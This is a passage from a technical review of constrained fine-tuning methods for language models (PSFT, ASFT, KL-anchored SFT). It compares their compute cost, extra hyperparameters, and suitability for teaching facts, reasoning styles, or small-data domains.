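A method can also use more computation because it needs more training steps. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Zhu and colleagues selected the PSFT checkpoint at step 1,300 and the SFT checkpoint at step 700. With a third more computation per step, PSFT would have used about 2.5 times as much in total to reach a similar mathematics score.

Part of this delay comes from PSFT's low learning rate, but part comes from a problem with any limit based on probabilities, because an improbable token may be a mistake or something the model has yet to learn. For example, the medical answer with the misspelling "impoant" names the reaction between alcohol and the drug disulfiram in the same sentence. If the model assigns the misspelling and the name the same low probability, the loss treats them the same way.

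A formula in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) makes the tension easy to see in anchored methods. SFT with a KL penalty, as the section on KL anchors described, trains towards a blend of the target token, with weight 1/(1 + λ), and the reference model's distribution. For ASFT, the weight on the target token in each update is instead

weight = p/(p + λ)

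where p is the target token's current probability. The table compares the two weights at λ = 0.05.

| p | SFT with KL | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

When the target token's probability p is below λ, an ASFT update moves the model mostly toward the reference distribution. The weight on the target rises with p, so the token can still become likely, but only slowly. ASFT's updates are also smaller overall. With λ = 0.05 and p = 0.01, they are proportional to p + λ = 0.06, while those of SFT with KL are proportional to 1 + λ = 1.05.

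PSFT has a similar problem with style, since the words it clipped most are part of the long reasoning that the examples were meant to teach. A higher learning rate recovered the lost mathematics performance but slightly lowered the IFEval score.

### More settings to tune

Plain SFT already requires a learning rate, a batch size and a number of epochs. The constrained methods add the settings below.

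| Setting | Method | What the experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| Clip width | PSFT | 0.28 gave a good balance, and other medium values also worked |
| Refresh interval | PSFT | never refreshing prevented most learning; 4, 8 and 16 steps showed no clear trend |
| Warm-up length | PSFT | longer warm-ups raised mathematics scores, but IFEval scores cover only one length |
| Anchor weight | ASFT | about 0.1 was best in one sweep; the code documentation advises 0.03 for 16-bit training |
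| KL direction | ASFT | KL(base‖model) did better on three medical tests |
| Choice of reference | ASFT | no comparison |
| Mixing coefficient | Anchored Learning | target accuracy levelled off at small values, while general ability fell unevenly as the value rose |

The long-run growth that PSFT permits depends on both the clip width and the refresh interval. A limit of 28 per cent every eight steps permits about the same growth as 13 per cent every four steps or 64 per cent every sixteen.

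The learning rate matters just as much, because it determines whether a token reaches the limit before the next refresh. In one comparison, Zhu and colleagues kept the batch at 256 examples and the learning rate at 1 × 10⁻⁶ but cut the mini-batch from 32 examples to 16, which doubled the updates per batch from eight to sixteen. If the clip width was also the same, a token's permitted growth per batch didn't change. Yet the AIME-24 score rose from 19.38 to 21.56 and the IFEval score fell from 73.03 to 69.33, much as one would expect from a higher learning rate.

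Zhu and colleagues credit frequent refreshing, especially every four steps, with large gains. But they state a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ only for intervals of eight and sixteen steps, and remark that a higher rate can improve the target skill. The four-step run also has AIME scores identical to those of the run at 3 × 10⁻⁶, so its gain may come from the learning rate and not the refresh interval. For a developer, the share of tokens that the clip affects is probably more useful to watch than the clip width alone.

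ASFT seems less sensitive to the learning rate and batch size, as its medical results showed. Numerical precision is a greater concern. According to the code documentation, training tends to be less stable with DeepSpeed, a program that splits a model's training state across GPUs. This matters because ASFT needs extra memory, and large models usually have to be split in some way.

The choice of reference has received the least attention, although it determines which behaviour the anchor protects. An anchor to a model without safety training would not directly protect refusals learned later. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* suggests anchoring to both the base model and checkpoints from earlier tasks when a model learns several tasks in turn. Each full reference model would add another forward pass, though with LoRA the earlier checkpoints could be small sets of added matrices over the same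 frozen weights.

Trying three values for each of PSFT's three extra settings would make 27 combinations, and a developer would have to test each one on the model's earlier abilities as well as the new skill. Trying plain SFT at two or three learning rates would take about as much compute as a single PSFT run of the published length.

### Which constraint suits which purpose

For new facts, the ordinary SFT loss is the safer starting point because it keeps its full gradient on improbable tokens. A lower learning rate is the easiest protection to try. If that isn't enough, a small KL penalty is a reasonable addition, since it reduced forgetting in the experiments of Riemer and colleagues without reducing the gain on the new tasks. Those were writing tasks, however, and none of the experiments cleanly tests the learning of isolated facts.

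PSFT is the best-supported method for teaching a new style of reasoning, because it nearly matched SFT on long mathematical solutions and preserved far more of the models' ability to follow instructions. Omitting the SFT warm-up is better if instruction-following matters.

With little data, ASFT looks most useful when the model already has much of the relevant knowledge. Its lead over SFT on medical questions was 8.7 points with 10,000 examples and 4.3 with 100,000. For sets of about 1,000 examples, there is better evidence for using LoRA with a small KL penalty and mixing in some ordinary web text, as Riemer and colleagues did.

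If RL will follow, the score after SFT is a poor basis for choosing a fine-tuning method. *PriFT* reports that DFT gave a stronger model than SFT before RL but gained less from RL, especially on pass@16. The paper's own method, which takes its token weights from the frozen pretrained model, gave the best overall results after RL. PSFT and TailSFT also finished slightly ahead of SFT after RL. SFT at a low learning rate should also be compared, but the published RL runs do not include it.
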